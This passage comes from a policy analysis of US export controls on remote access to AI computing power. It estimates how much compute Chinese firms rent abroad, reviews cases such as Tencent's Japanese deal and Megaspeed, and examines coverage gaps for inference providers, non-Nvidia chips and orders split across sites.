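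The 2026 rule has the opposite effect. The company's own H100s remain subject to US export controls, so it needs a license before it lets a Chinese customer use more than about 758 of them. The Amazon capacity it resells is harder to reach, since the company never holds those chips. BIS also now requires a license to export the chips themselves to Indonesia and four other countries, so it can ask about the Jakarta company's customers before anything ships.

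| Cloud outside the United States | 2024 proposed rule | 2026 remote access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resells a US provider's machines | Must identify its customers | Unclear, since it does not hold the chips |
| Owns US-controlled chips and has a Chinese customer above 12 million TPP | No duties | Needs a license |
| Owns US-controlled chips and has only small Chinese customers | No duties | Probably no license for serving them |
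| Owns US-controlled chips and has no customers from arms-embargoed countries | No duties | No license for serving them |
| Owns chips outside US jurisdiction | No duties | No duties |

The gap in the fourth row is probably the largest, because a German cloud could host an Indian developer's frontier training run without reporting it to anyone.

Some foreign clouds face closer control because of where they are. Morrison Foerster notes that the 2026 rule restores older license requirements for chips sent to three groups of countries, one of which includes the Gulf states. BIS can therefore attach conditions to each shipment to a data center in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. It usually can't do this for data centers in Frankfurt, London or Tokyo, because chips sent there need a license only if a Chinese company is the owner or a large customer.

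### How much do Chinese companies rent?

No public record shows how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. The IAPS brief takes its figure of 670,000 H100-equivalents from a newsletter article by King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* That figure is the low end of a range that extends to about 9 million.

King obtained the upper figure by subtraction. AI chipmakers sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. King subtracted the chips sold to China and to companies that rent nothing out, which left about 16 million, and then the capacity that cloud companies had set aside for US frontier developers, which left 11 million. After sorting through Nvidia's remaining customers, King concluded that about 9 million were available to rent.

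Chinese companies could use 9 million H100-equivalents only if they rented every available chip in the world. This figure is useful mainly as an upper limit, and King calls it "outsized" compared with what journalists and companies have reported.

King based the lower figure on investigative journalism, press releases and earnings calls that described Chinese companies renting particular amounts. Such a total misses unreported deals. It can also be too high, because a company may announce more chips than it installs, and King's article refers to capacity in Malaysia that China "is renting, or will be renting". King still considers 670,000 the likely amount, provided the reports are accurate. The range covers rentals from both American and foreign companies, so it does not show how much business a duty limited to US clouds would miss.

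The claim that rentals could raise China's computing power by 60 percent also depends on an estimate of how much China already has. If 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would be a 60 percent increase, the starting amount is about 1.1 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a total near 2 million. Its median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. Measured against that total, the rented chips would add only about a third. Epoch's figures also imply that China's legal imports and domestic production together are close to 1.1 million, so the starting amount behind the 60 percent claim may exclude smuggled chips.

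The two totals are similar but count different chips. Epoch's 660,000 chips physically entered China in violation of US law. King's 670,000 stayed in data centers outside China, and Chinese customers used them over the internet, mostly legally at the time. Customer screening could reveal this remote use but would do little about the illegal shipments.

Other estimates support the general scale. King cites a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk that put China's rented compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents. In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino instead estimated that China would need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents to train and run its models. That was nearly the same as a colleague's separate count of chips from every source, though Corvino acknowledged that both figures could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

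Corvino's figure is 2.8 million, and Epoch's figures imply 2 million. The difference of 800,000 falls between King's lower figure and the simulation's result. This agreement is encouraging but weak, because Epoch's 90 percent range for smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a span wider than 800,000.

### Tencent's chips in Japan

The best-documented rental is also one of the largest. In December 2025 Barron's reported that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had secured access to 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. The deal was worth $1.2 billion, or $80,000 per chip, and the chips were B200s, according to research by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At the speed of the Blackwell racks described earlier, 15,000 chips would equal about 38,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 50 times the threshold in the 2026 rule, and fewer than twenty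 deals of this size would add up to King's lower figure.

Tencent could not have bought the same chips for its own data centers without a license, but renting them was legal. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, accepted that renting was legal in a letter urging the Senate to stop such deals. Datasection now needs a license by 17 February 2027 to continue. However, Tencent also runs social media services, so it could claim that some of the chips fall under the rule's exception for recommender systems.

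Alibaba and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to train their latest language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It also found that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries. Much of the region's new capacity is meant for Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years. One signed in 2025 would run until at least 2030, well past the February deadline.

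Being on a US blacklist did not necessarily stop a company from renting computing power. The ARI letter cites a Financial Times investigation which found that iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition company the United States had sanctioned over human rights, had used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers. The sanctions kept suppliers from selling iFlytek the chips but did not clearly prevent cloud companies from giving it remote access to them.

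### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore with subsidiaries in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. It faces suspicion that Nvidia chips bought for Southeast Asia ended up in China, which would be smuggling. A second suspicion is that the chips stayed in Southeast Asia while Chinese companies used them remotely, which US law generally allowed until November 2026 if the cloud company had no Chinese parent.

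Few of the facts are official. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave a short chronology in a joint statement of 16 November. Commerce began investigating possible export control violations in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an on-site check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announces no charges and refers only to criminal conduct "that may have occurred".

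A week later BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything subject to US export rules, and BIS will normally deny it. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips, but BIS did not say that a diversion had taken place.

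*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, with some of the chips possibly going to China. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor.

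These remain allegations. Megaspeed says it takes US export law extremely seriously and that verifiable evidence does not support the reports. Press reports describe Apex, a Singapore company on the same list, as a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. Singapore's police had found no offence by mid-November but were still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

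If the report about Johor is correct, an ordinary inspection might have found nothing wrong. Inspectors can check whether the chips are still in the building by counting the servers and comparing serial numbers with the sales records, but this doesn't show who is using the chips from another country. To find that out, investigators need the cloud company's customer records and a reason to trust those records.

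BIS listed three of the seven companies under Malaysia, including PT Megaspeed International. But the Malaysian trade ministry replied that PT Megaspeed was not a Malaysian entity and did not operate or rent a data center in the country. Tan describes it as an Indonesian subsidiary. A small cloud company screening its customers would have to sort out similar corporate groups with far fewer resources than a government has.

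### What other countries require

China probably has the broadest identification duty of any major host country. Its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires companies that provide cloud services or server hosting to obtain their customers' real identities. The law is meant for domestic policing. Chinese investigators can use these records to trace a customer of Alibaba Cloud, but American investigators cannot expect the same access.

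Singapore has so far acted mainly against false statements by buyers of hardware. In July 2026 prosecutors charged four companies with false representation. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that servers from Dell and Super Micro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia. On 13 November a fifth individual faced 41 charges in a case involving 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The courts have not yet decided whether the accused are guilty.

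These cases concern purchases, but prosecutors could presumably use the same law against a customer who lied to a cloud company to rent chips. The law does not, however, require the cloud company to ask customers any questions. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said he does not want companies to use the country to get around US controls, but that statement does not specify what cloud companies should check.

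Malaysia's position changed quickly in November 2026. Controls it introduced in 2025 covered the movement of US-made AI chips, but not the use of chips that stayed in the country. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he could not see what law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own data centers.

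At the same event, Johari said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers. Anyone applying to build one would have to disclose who will operate it, where it will be and how many GPUs they plan to bring in. This would help officials notice missing chips, but it might not reveal a Chinese company renting chips from the operator unless the law also required a list of customers.

Six days later, Johari told data center operators to comply with the new US rule, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports. He was also asking Washington what the rule meant for licensing and for data center services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). On 24 November the ministry said Malaysia's investment authority would advise operators not to host,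 lease space to or serve the seven companies on the Entity List.

That advice goes further than the Entity List, which mainly restricts shipments of goods, software and technology. But the advice names only seven companies, so an operator can follow it by checking a short list, without learning more about its other customers.

In the Gulf states, the most important conditions come from US licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips each. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. License conditions can produce stricter screening than a general law would, but that depends on what BIS writes into each license and how closely it checks afterward. They also give a Gulf company no reason to apply the same standards to chips it obtained without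 them.

Japan, the UK and the EU do not appear to impose a general duty on cloud companies to verify who owns a customer. Japan's 2025 AI law relies largely on voluntary cooperation. The UK and the EU require larger cloud companies to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents, which is different from verifying customers. EU law requires companies that register internet domain names to verify their customers' identities, but it has no equivalent for renting thousands of AI chips. Sanctions laws in all three places forbid business with people and companies on their lists, so a careful cloud company will check customers' names, but most Chinese AI companies are not listed.

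### When the developer has to report

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the company that develops a model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the level in Biden's order, poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must also document the computing power used in training, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. A company that rents chips to the developer has none of these duties.

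This approach helps find frontier models because a developer knows what it trained and how much compute it used, whether it rented chips in three countries or owns them all. Google has to report a qualifying model it offers in Europe even though no outside cloud company was involved. The duty applies to American and Chinese developers that put such models on the European market, wherever they trained them.

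But the Commission depends on the developer's honesty, because no seller is required to confirm the numbers. A Chinese company that trained a model in Frankfurt and released it only in China would generally have nothing to report. The AI Act covers models on the European market and was not meant to enforce export controls or find hackers who rent servers. For those purposes, Europe's clouds have almost no more duty to screen customers than they had before the Act.

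### Do strict rules push customers abroad?

American cloud companies have argued since 2021 that identity checks would send foreign customers to competitors abroad. The usual reply is that those competitors also need American chips. The strength of that reply depends on whether the US duty to check identities applies to the cloud company or to the chip.

The 2024 proposal applied to US cloud companies. A French developer that did not want a US provider to report its training plans to Washington could have rented the same Nvidia chips from a European neocloud. It would probably have been more worried about confidentiality and losing access in a political dispute than about the small cost of the checks. US control of the chip supply would not have kept this customer with a US provider, because BIS's proposal did not require the European neocloud to identify its customers.

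A duty that applies to the chip is much harder to escape by changing suppliers. A foreign cloud that refuses to comply risks its future supply of chips, and it has few alternatives at present. King estimates that in 2026 China will own less than 5 percent as much computing power as the United States. The ARI letter quotes a Tencent vice president calling the shortage of graphics cards and computing resources the company's most severe problem in developing AI.

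Malaysia's reaction also supports the reply. The government told operators to comply within days, though it could have told Washington that renting out chips on Malaysian soil was Malaysia's business. It had a lot to lose by provoking tighter limits on chips. The industry had attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, and data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of all the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

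Lenders may enforce the rule too. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a property consultant in Johor who expects projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers to have trouble raising money. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project predicted that up to half of the power capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. This is one unnamed person's guess, and operators had reserved some of that capacity early just to fix the price. Others in the industry expected less damage, because Malaysian data centers also run social media and online shopping services.

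The threat of losing future chips is weaker for an operator that needs no more. BIS could put it on the Entity List, but the chips it already had would keep running. The operator's lenders and landlord might be more cautious, especially if the host government sided with Washington.

The 2026 rule very probably doesn't cover data centers in the United States, so it could also push some Chinese customers to rent computing power there. American cloud companies could then gain business from customers the rule was meant to keep away from American chips.

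Extending a chip-based duty to all customers would answer the objection to the 2024 proposal more fully. BIS could require chip buyers to identify everyone who rents the chips as a condition of the license, as it did in January 2026 for certain exports to China. To do the same for sales to Europe or Japan, it would first have to require licenses for ordinary sales to close allies. The AI Diffusion Rule attempted something similar, and protests from allied governments helped end it. The United States probably has enough influence over chip supplies to impose such a condition today, but doing so would give foreign clouds a stronger reason to buy chips elsewhere.

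## Do the duties reach inference providers and chips not made by Nvidia?

US export controls apply to AMD's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, because BIS goes by a chip's performance, not its maker. Nearly every rule and proposal would cover a company that rents a bare server, but almost none clearly covers one that buys answers from a finished model running on the same server.

The gap for inference providers is separate from the gap for chips not made by Nvidia. A customer can buy answers from a model that runs on Nvidia H100s, or rent a bare server full of Google's chips. People often confuse the two gaps, partly because some inference providers, such as Groq and Cerebras, also design their own chips.

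### Four uses of one server

The 2024 proposed rule would have treated a service as IaaS if the customer could run software that was "not predefined". Suppose a US cloud company has a server with eight H100s and can sell access to it in four ways.

Renting out the bare server is clearly IaaS.

The company could instead offer managed training, in which it sets up the machines and restarts jobs that fail. This probably still qualifies if the customer sends its own training code, but not if it only picks a model from a menu. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise concluded that the definition could include platform services on which customers run their own software. Some products, such as Tinker from the US start-up Thinking Machines Lab, fall between these two cases. Tinker's customers write a training program that runs on their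 own computers and sends instructions to Thinking Machines' chips. The customer designs the training, but the chips run only Thinking Machines' software.

Hosting is harder to classify. The customer uploads a model it has already trained, and the cloud company uses it to answer questions. If the customer includes its own program for running the model, the service probably passes the test. If it uploads only the weights, the answer depends on whether weights are software. BIS did not address this in 2024, but it later put the weights of the most advanced models in category 4E091. The E stands for technology, whereas software categories have a D. That suggests weights alone are not software, though BIS has since removed the category. On this reading, a cloud company would have to check a customer who uploaded a short script but not one who uploaded only the weights of a frontier model.

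Finally, the company could sell access to a fixed model through an API. The customer sends only questions, so this probably isn't IaaS. But many models can now write a program and run it on the provider's machines to answer a question, and nobody predefined that program. A literal reading of the test might cover these services, though BIS probably did not intend that.

### How far should the Remote Access Security Act go?

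The same question has come up in Congress, where the House and Senate have yet to agree on a text of the Remote Access Security Act. The Senate version uses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) definition of IaaS, under which the customer controls the operating system. IAPS considered this definition too narrow because managed training customers don't have that control.

IAPS wanted the bill to add NIST's definition of platform as a service (PaaS) and to name managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. Including "operate" would cover services for hosting models as well as training them.

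| Service | 2024 "not predefined" test | Senate bill | Senate bill with IAPS's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare server | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Managed training | Probably covered if the customer supplies code | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Hosting the customer's own model | Probably covered if the customer supplies code, otherwise unclear | Probably not covered | Covered |
| API to a fixed model | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |

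The main worry about a broader definition, raised by IAPS, is that it could give the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services". The Senate bill applies to everything on the Commerce Control List, the list of goods, software and technology that BIS controls. That includes many everyday computers and encryption products, although most of them need a license only for a few destinations. It also includes some programs that engineers use to design chips. If the bill covered SaaS too, BIS could restrict access to these programs through a web browser.

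Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the bill to advanced AI chips while still covering managed training. IAPS listed this option but preferred to keep the whole Commerce Control List, and its brief gives little explanation of why the bill needs to reach so far beyond chips. The case for adding PaaS is stronger, because a developer can train the same model on a managed platform as on chips rented directly.

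Rules on SaaS could also affect access to AI models themselves. In 2026 the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on rules about military intelligence users and did not make clear whether using a model over the internet counted as exporting it. Anthropic cut off access to the models, so it apparently thought remote use was covered. IAPS argued that Congress could include SaaS in the bill if it set clear limits, so that officials would not have to stretch rules written for other purposes.

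### Does the 2026 rule cover API customers?

The 2026 remote access rule does not depend on whether a service is IaaS or PaaS. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes it as covering "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". A Chinese company that uses 800 H100s in Malaysia through a managed training platform has at least indirect access to them. The gap that IAPS identified is therefore smaller for data centers abroad than when the Senate wrote its bill, but it remains for data centers in the United States, which the 2026 rule very probably doesn't cover.

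It is less clear whether a Chinese company buying answers through an API has access to computing power. The rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a company, and BIS wants to prevent the running of advanced models as well as their training. Answering the company's questions requires running chips, so BIS could argue that the provider is supplying computing power for the company.

The main argument against this reading is that BIS previously did not treat remote use of hosted software as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An API customer uses a model in much the same way. The AI Diffusion Rule would also generally not have restricted API services.

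BIS addresses inference more explicitly in its January 2026 policy on exports of certain chips to China, which requires the buyer's facility to manage and limit IaaS, "including AI model training and inference". A company offering IaaS on those chips must not give military users or other forbidden parties remote access to "any algorithm trained on" them. That could cover an API to a model long after its training ended. The buyer also needs BIS's agreement to give the model's weights to anyone not disclosed in the application. These conditions apply only to chips exported under that policy, and BIS's summary of the remote access rule includes nothing similar.

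### What inference can do

A company can take a model it never trained and run thousands of copies as agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software or searching a network for weaknesses. It can also use the model's answers to train another model.

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token, which is a word or part of one. A common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If 758 H100s run the model at 10 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they produce

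758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 375,000 tokens per second.

The 10 percent is an assumption. It is lower than the 40 percent used for training because a chip generating text often has to wait for weights to arrive from memory.

At that rate, the chips could keep 7,500 agents working around the clock at 50 tokens a second each, producing about 32 billion tokens a day. Buying that many tokens through an API for a year would cost about $12 million, assuming a price of $1 per million tokens. Renting the chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $13 million, so the API is a realistic alternative to renting servers for this customer.

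A training threshold would not cover any of this use. The 758 chips would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, or 2.4 percent of the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order. Even a customer who used fifty times as much would not trigger a report, because the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring reports only on training.

Generating training data takes even less compute. The same model could produce a trillion tokens with 2 × 10²³ operations, for about $1 million. A developer could then train a smaller model on the text using its own chips. This technique, called distillation, lets the developer copy some of the larger model's abilities without having to develop them from scratch. The smaller model usually remains weaker than the larger one, and many API providers forbid customers from using answers in this way. But no compute threshold would catch distillation, because the API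 provider sells only inference and the developer's own training run may be far too small to report.

Reinforcement learning makes the line between training and inference even less clear. A model attempts a task many times, and the developer adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that worked. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take more compute than adjusting the weights. A developer could rent one group of machines for the attempts and another for the adjustments. Biden's order did not specify whether the work on both groups counted toward the 10²⁶ operations.

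The EU's AI Act deals with this better because one of its recitals counts all computation meant to improve a model before release, including the generation of artificial training data. A developer can apply this definition because it knows what the data are for, but a cloud company usually can't tell whether a customer will just read a model's output or train a model on it.

Egan and Heim's threshold would have counted all of a customer's use of rented chips, including inference. But if an inference provider rents 20,000 H100s, the cloud company's customer is that provider. The people using the provider's API are as hard for the cloud company to see as a reseller's customers.

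Unlike companies that rent out bare machines, inference providers can normally see customers' questions and the model's answers. They can notice someone trying to write malicious software and cut off the account, and they keep control of the weights. For catching hackers, records of these exchanges may be more useful than a verified name and address. Some providers also screen customers voluntarily. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from China and other places it does not serve. But any provider can host an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use, and a small provider competing on price has little reason to investigate who owns its customers.

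### Chips from AMD, Google and others

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the main performance test for AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A data center chip falls under the strictest category if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. A less powerful chip can still fall under it if it has high performance for its area, which stops makers from dividing one powerful chip into several small ones. The October 2022 test covered only chips that also had fast connections to other chips. Nvidia designed versions with slower connections for China, and BIS dropped that condition a year later.

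The table compares several chips with this test and with the 12 million TPP threshold in the 2026 remote access rule. The figures come from the makers' advertised peak speeds.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 3.3 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 (8-bit) | 20,920 | 4.4 | 574 |
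| AMD MI355X | About 10,100 (6-bit) | About 60,600 | 12.6 | About 200 |
| Google TPUv7 | 4,614 (8-bit) | 36,912 | 7.7 | 326 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | About 2,520 (8-bit) | About 20,200 | 4.2 | About 600 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | At least 12,500 (16-bit, estimated) | At least 200,000 | At least 42 | About 60 or fewer |
| Groq's first chip | 750 (8-bit) | 6,000 | 1.3 | About 2,000 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 | About 1,200 (8-bit) | About 9,600 | 2.0 | About 1,250 |

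Cerebras makes a chip from an entire silicon wafer and advertises a speed of 125,000 trillion operations per second. That figure appears to include a large gain from sparsity, which the export rules exclude. The table therefore uses only a tenth of the advertised speed, and the chip's TPP is still more than twelve times that of an H100.

All of these chips pass the test, regardless of who owns the company that designed them. Google and Amazon use their chips mainly in their own data centers, but sending one to a data center abroad is still an export. If Google shipped TPUs to Japan knowing that a Chinese customer would use more than 325 of them, it would need a license. AMD and Cerebras sell their chips to other companies. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion and hired its founder, so the newest Groq chips are Nvidia products. Groq itself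 stayed in business as a cloud company.

BIS has also made it harder for unknown chip designers to avoid the controls. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips fall into the strictest category and are meant for data centers, unless this is disproved in an approved way. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese customer after a chip made by TSMC was found in a Huawei processor. According to Morrison Foerster, the 2026 rule removes some of the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based.

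TPP measures a chip's calculating speed, but inference also depends heavily on how quickly the chip can read from memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but generates text faster because it can read from memory about 43 percent faster. BIS took this into account in January 2026 by limiting its case-by-case policy for China to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The policy's examples are the H200 and the AMD MI325X, whose TPP is just below the limit.

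The memory limit has a weakness, however, because BIS counts only the connection to DRAM, a type of memory on separate chips. Groq-type chips keep the model's weights in faster memory on the chip itself. A chip designed for fast inference could therefore score very low on a measure that is partly about inference. It would still need a license for China, but it could meet the performance conditions for the more lenient policy.

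### Huawei's Ascend chips

China's best-known AI chips are Huawei's Ascend series. Judging from Huawei's large systems, the Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of about 12,500, roughly four fifths of an H100's, which would easily meet the US performance test. But US rules can apply only if the chip falls under US jurisdiction, and Huawei is a Chinese company.

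BIS claims jurisdiction anyway. In May 2025 guidance, it said that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were probably made with US software or equipment and without the necessary licenses. The export rules forbid people to buy, use or service an item they know was made or supplied in violation of those rules. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US law, but it soon changed the announcement to a warning about the risks of using them. China's commerce ministry objected and threatened legal action against anyone who enforced the American position.

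The guidance does not require an Ascend cloud to identify its customers. If BIS is right, the operator already risks breaking US law, whether or not its customers are Chinese. If a court disagreed, or if Huawei made a later chip without any US technology, the operator would have no duty under US export controls to check its customers. An operator that uses Ascend chips against BIS's advice also seems unlikely to ask BIS for a license to serve a Chinese company.

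US pressure can still discourage other countries from hosting these chips. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the remarks within about a day. A Malaysian data center that relies on Nvidia has much more to lose from a dispute with Washington than one that uses only Chinese hardware.

For now, China has few such chips to spare. IFP (2026), a think tank, estimated that the January policy could allow exports to China of up to a million chips, mostly H200s, with about four times the computing power of China's own production for the year. Since an H200 has the same TPP as an H100, China's production comes to roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. King's lower estimate of what Chinese companies rent abroad is more than twice that. China has also obtained more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips despite the controls, according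 to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Ascend clouds abroad are therefore probably a small gap today, but the gap would grow with Huawei's production.

### Adding up different chips

Regulators can combine different chips fairly easily if they only want to know how much capacity a customer has. TPP gives every chip a rating on the same scale. A customer with 400 H100s and 200 TPUv7s in one data center has

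400 × 15,832 + 200 × 36,912 ≈ 13.7 million TPP.

The two groups of chips exceed the 2026 threshold only when counted together. To check this, the data center needs only a list of its chips and their official ratings. Chipmakers already have to work out these ratings for export purposes, and an independent American laboratory has to confirm them for certain exports to China.

It is harder to count the operations a customer has performed. The earlier figure of about 10²⁴ operations for a thirty-day job on 1,000 H100s assumed 16-bit numbers. If the customer used 8-bit numbers at the same percentage of peak speed, the total would be twice as high. On Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, the 4-bit rate is about six times the 16-bit rate. A cloud company that knows only the number of chips and the hours could therefore be wrong by a factor of six, and it would also have to guess how busy the chips were.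 A threshold in FLOP usually counts all operations equally, whereas TPP gives more weight to those on longer numbers.

Cerebras's chip can skip many calculations that involve zeros, so a regulator would also have to decide whether to count the skipped operations. If the regulator counted them, a customer might appear to have done several times more work than the chip performed.

API services are the hardest to convert into a number of chips, because one chip often processes requests from many customers at once. A provider with 10,000 H100s could allocate them in proportion to the tokens each customer buys. A Chinese company that bought 8 percent of the tokens would then be using the equivalent of 800 H100s, enough to exceed the 2026 threshold. But a token from a large model takes more computing power than one from a small model, and a customer might use 20 percent of the chips for an hour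 and none for the rest of the day. The provider would need to know whether BIS wanted peak or average use.

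## Could a buyer stay below a threshold by dividing work among providers?

A buyer can divide many kinds of AI work among several providers and stay below the threshold at each one. Running a finished model is the easiest work to divide, because the providers' sites hardly need to communicate. A single large training run is much harder to divide, since the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model. Newer methods have made dividing a training run easier, but the largest public run over the internet was still far smaller than the runs behind leading models.

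Dividing a job among providers to stay below a threshold is called compute structuring. It resembles splitting up bank deposits to avoid reporting requirements, which Egan and Heim note Congress made a crime. Regulators would find it harder to treat divided chip rentals the same way, because AI companies have ordinary reasons to use several providers, such as price, availability and avoiding dependence on one supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from several clouds without trying to avoid any threshold.

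### What each rule counts

| Rule or proposal | What counts toward the threshold | What the total leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposed rule, with the threshold in Biden's order | Operations used to train one model | Training outside a single very large data center, and any share of the work the seller doesn't know about |
| 2026 remote access rule | Chip capacity that serves companies from the listed countries at one data center or several linked ones | Data centers without such links |
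| Small-order exception in the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule | Chips shipped to one recipient in a year | Other recipients and other years |
| Egan and Heim's scheme | All of a customer's operations with one provider | Other providers, unless they share information |
| EU AI Act | All operations used to develop one model | Nothing, if the developer reports honestly |

The 2024 proposal would have required providers to report any foreign customer's transaction that could result in a large enough model, but only if they knew that it could. Suppose a French developer had divided a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations equally among three US providers. All three transactions would arguably have been reportable, because each contributed to a model above the threshold in Biden's order. But each provider would have seen only 4 × 10²⁵ operations and would have had no reason to file a report unless it learned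 about the other two transactions.

The 2024 proposal required identity checks for purchases of any size, so a foreign customer could not have avoided them by buying less from each provider. Each US provider would have checked the customer separately.

Under the 2026 remote access rule, BIS counts capacity by data center. Suppose a Japanese operator has unconnected sites in Osaka and Fukuoka and rents 700 H100s at each to the same Chinese company. The operator can see from its own contracts that the company is renting 1,400 H100s, nearly twice the threshold of about 758. Yet neither site exceeds the threshold alone, so the operator apparently needs no license. The same would be true if the company rented from two different operators.

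US export law forbids transactions intended to evade its rules. An operator that suggested splitting an order to avoid a license would be taking a serious risk. But a customer might use two sites because neither had 1,400 free chips, so investigators would have to show that the customer split the order to avoid the license requirement.

The small-order exception in the AI Diffusion Rule counted chips sold rather than chips in use. A recipient could have received about 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 in January, when a new annual allowance began. After three years it would have had about 5,100 chips and could have used them all together. A corporate group could have bought more through several subsidiaries unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated them as one recipient. BIS knew about a related problem when it wrote the rule, citing credible reports that Chinese companies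 had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries where the controls did not apply.

### How many sites would a large run need?

Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, using only foreign sites below the 2026 threshold. Each site can provide at most 757 H100s. At 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed, the run takes about 70 million H100-hours, or about 32,500 H100s for 90 days, as in the earlier marketplace example. The company therefore needs

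32,500 ÷ 757 ≈ 43 sites

The calculation assumes that the chips run continuously for the full 90 days, that dividing the run wastes none of their computing power, and that BIS would not treat the sites as linked. More powerful chips would not usually reduce the number of sites, because BIS set the threshold in TPP and a faster chip counts for more toward that limit.

A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, needs about 3,250 H100s. Five sites could supply them, and four could finish the run in 97 days.

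The results change considerably with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Sites for 10²⁶ operations | Sites for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 16-bit numbers, no loss from dividing the run | 43 | 5 |
| The run takes a year | 11 | 2 |
| The model trains on 8-bit numbers at the same percentage of peak speed | 22 | 3 |
| Dividing the run wastes half the work | 86 | 9 |

The 2026 rule does not limit how long a customer keeps its chips, so a patient company could manage with fewer sites. But AI improves so quickly that a long run may be out of date before it ends. A competitor could start later, with better chips, better software and more money, and still finish first. Researchers at Epoch AI derived a formula for the longest run worth starting:

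longest run = 1 ÷ (growth in computing per dollar + growth in software efficiency + growth in spending)

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that these three multiply by 1.37, 3 and 3.5 a year. As continuous growth rates, they add up to about 2.7 per year, so the longest run is about four and a half months. Completing 10²⁶ operations in that time would need 29 sites. A company that cannot buy better chips next year might reasonably accept a longer run.

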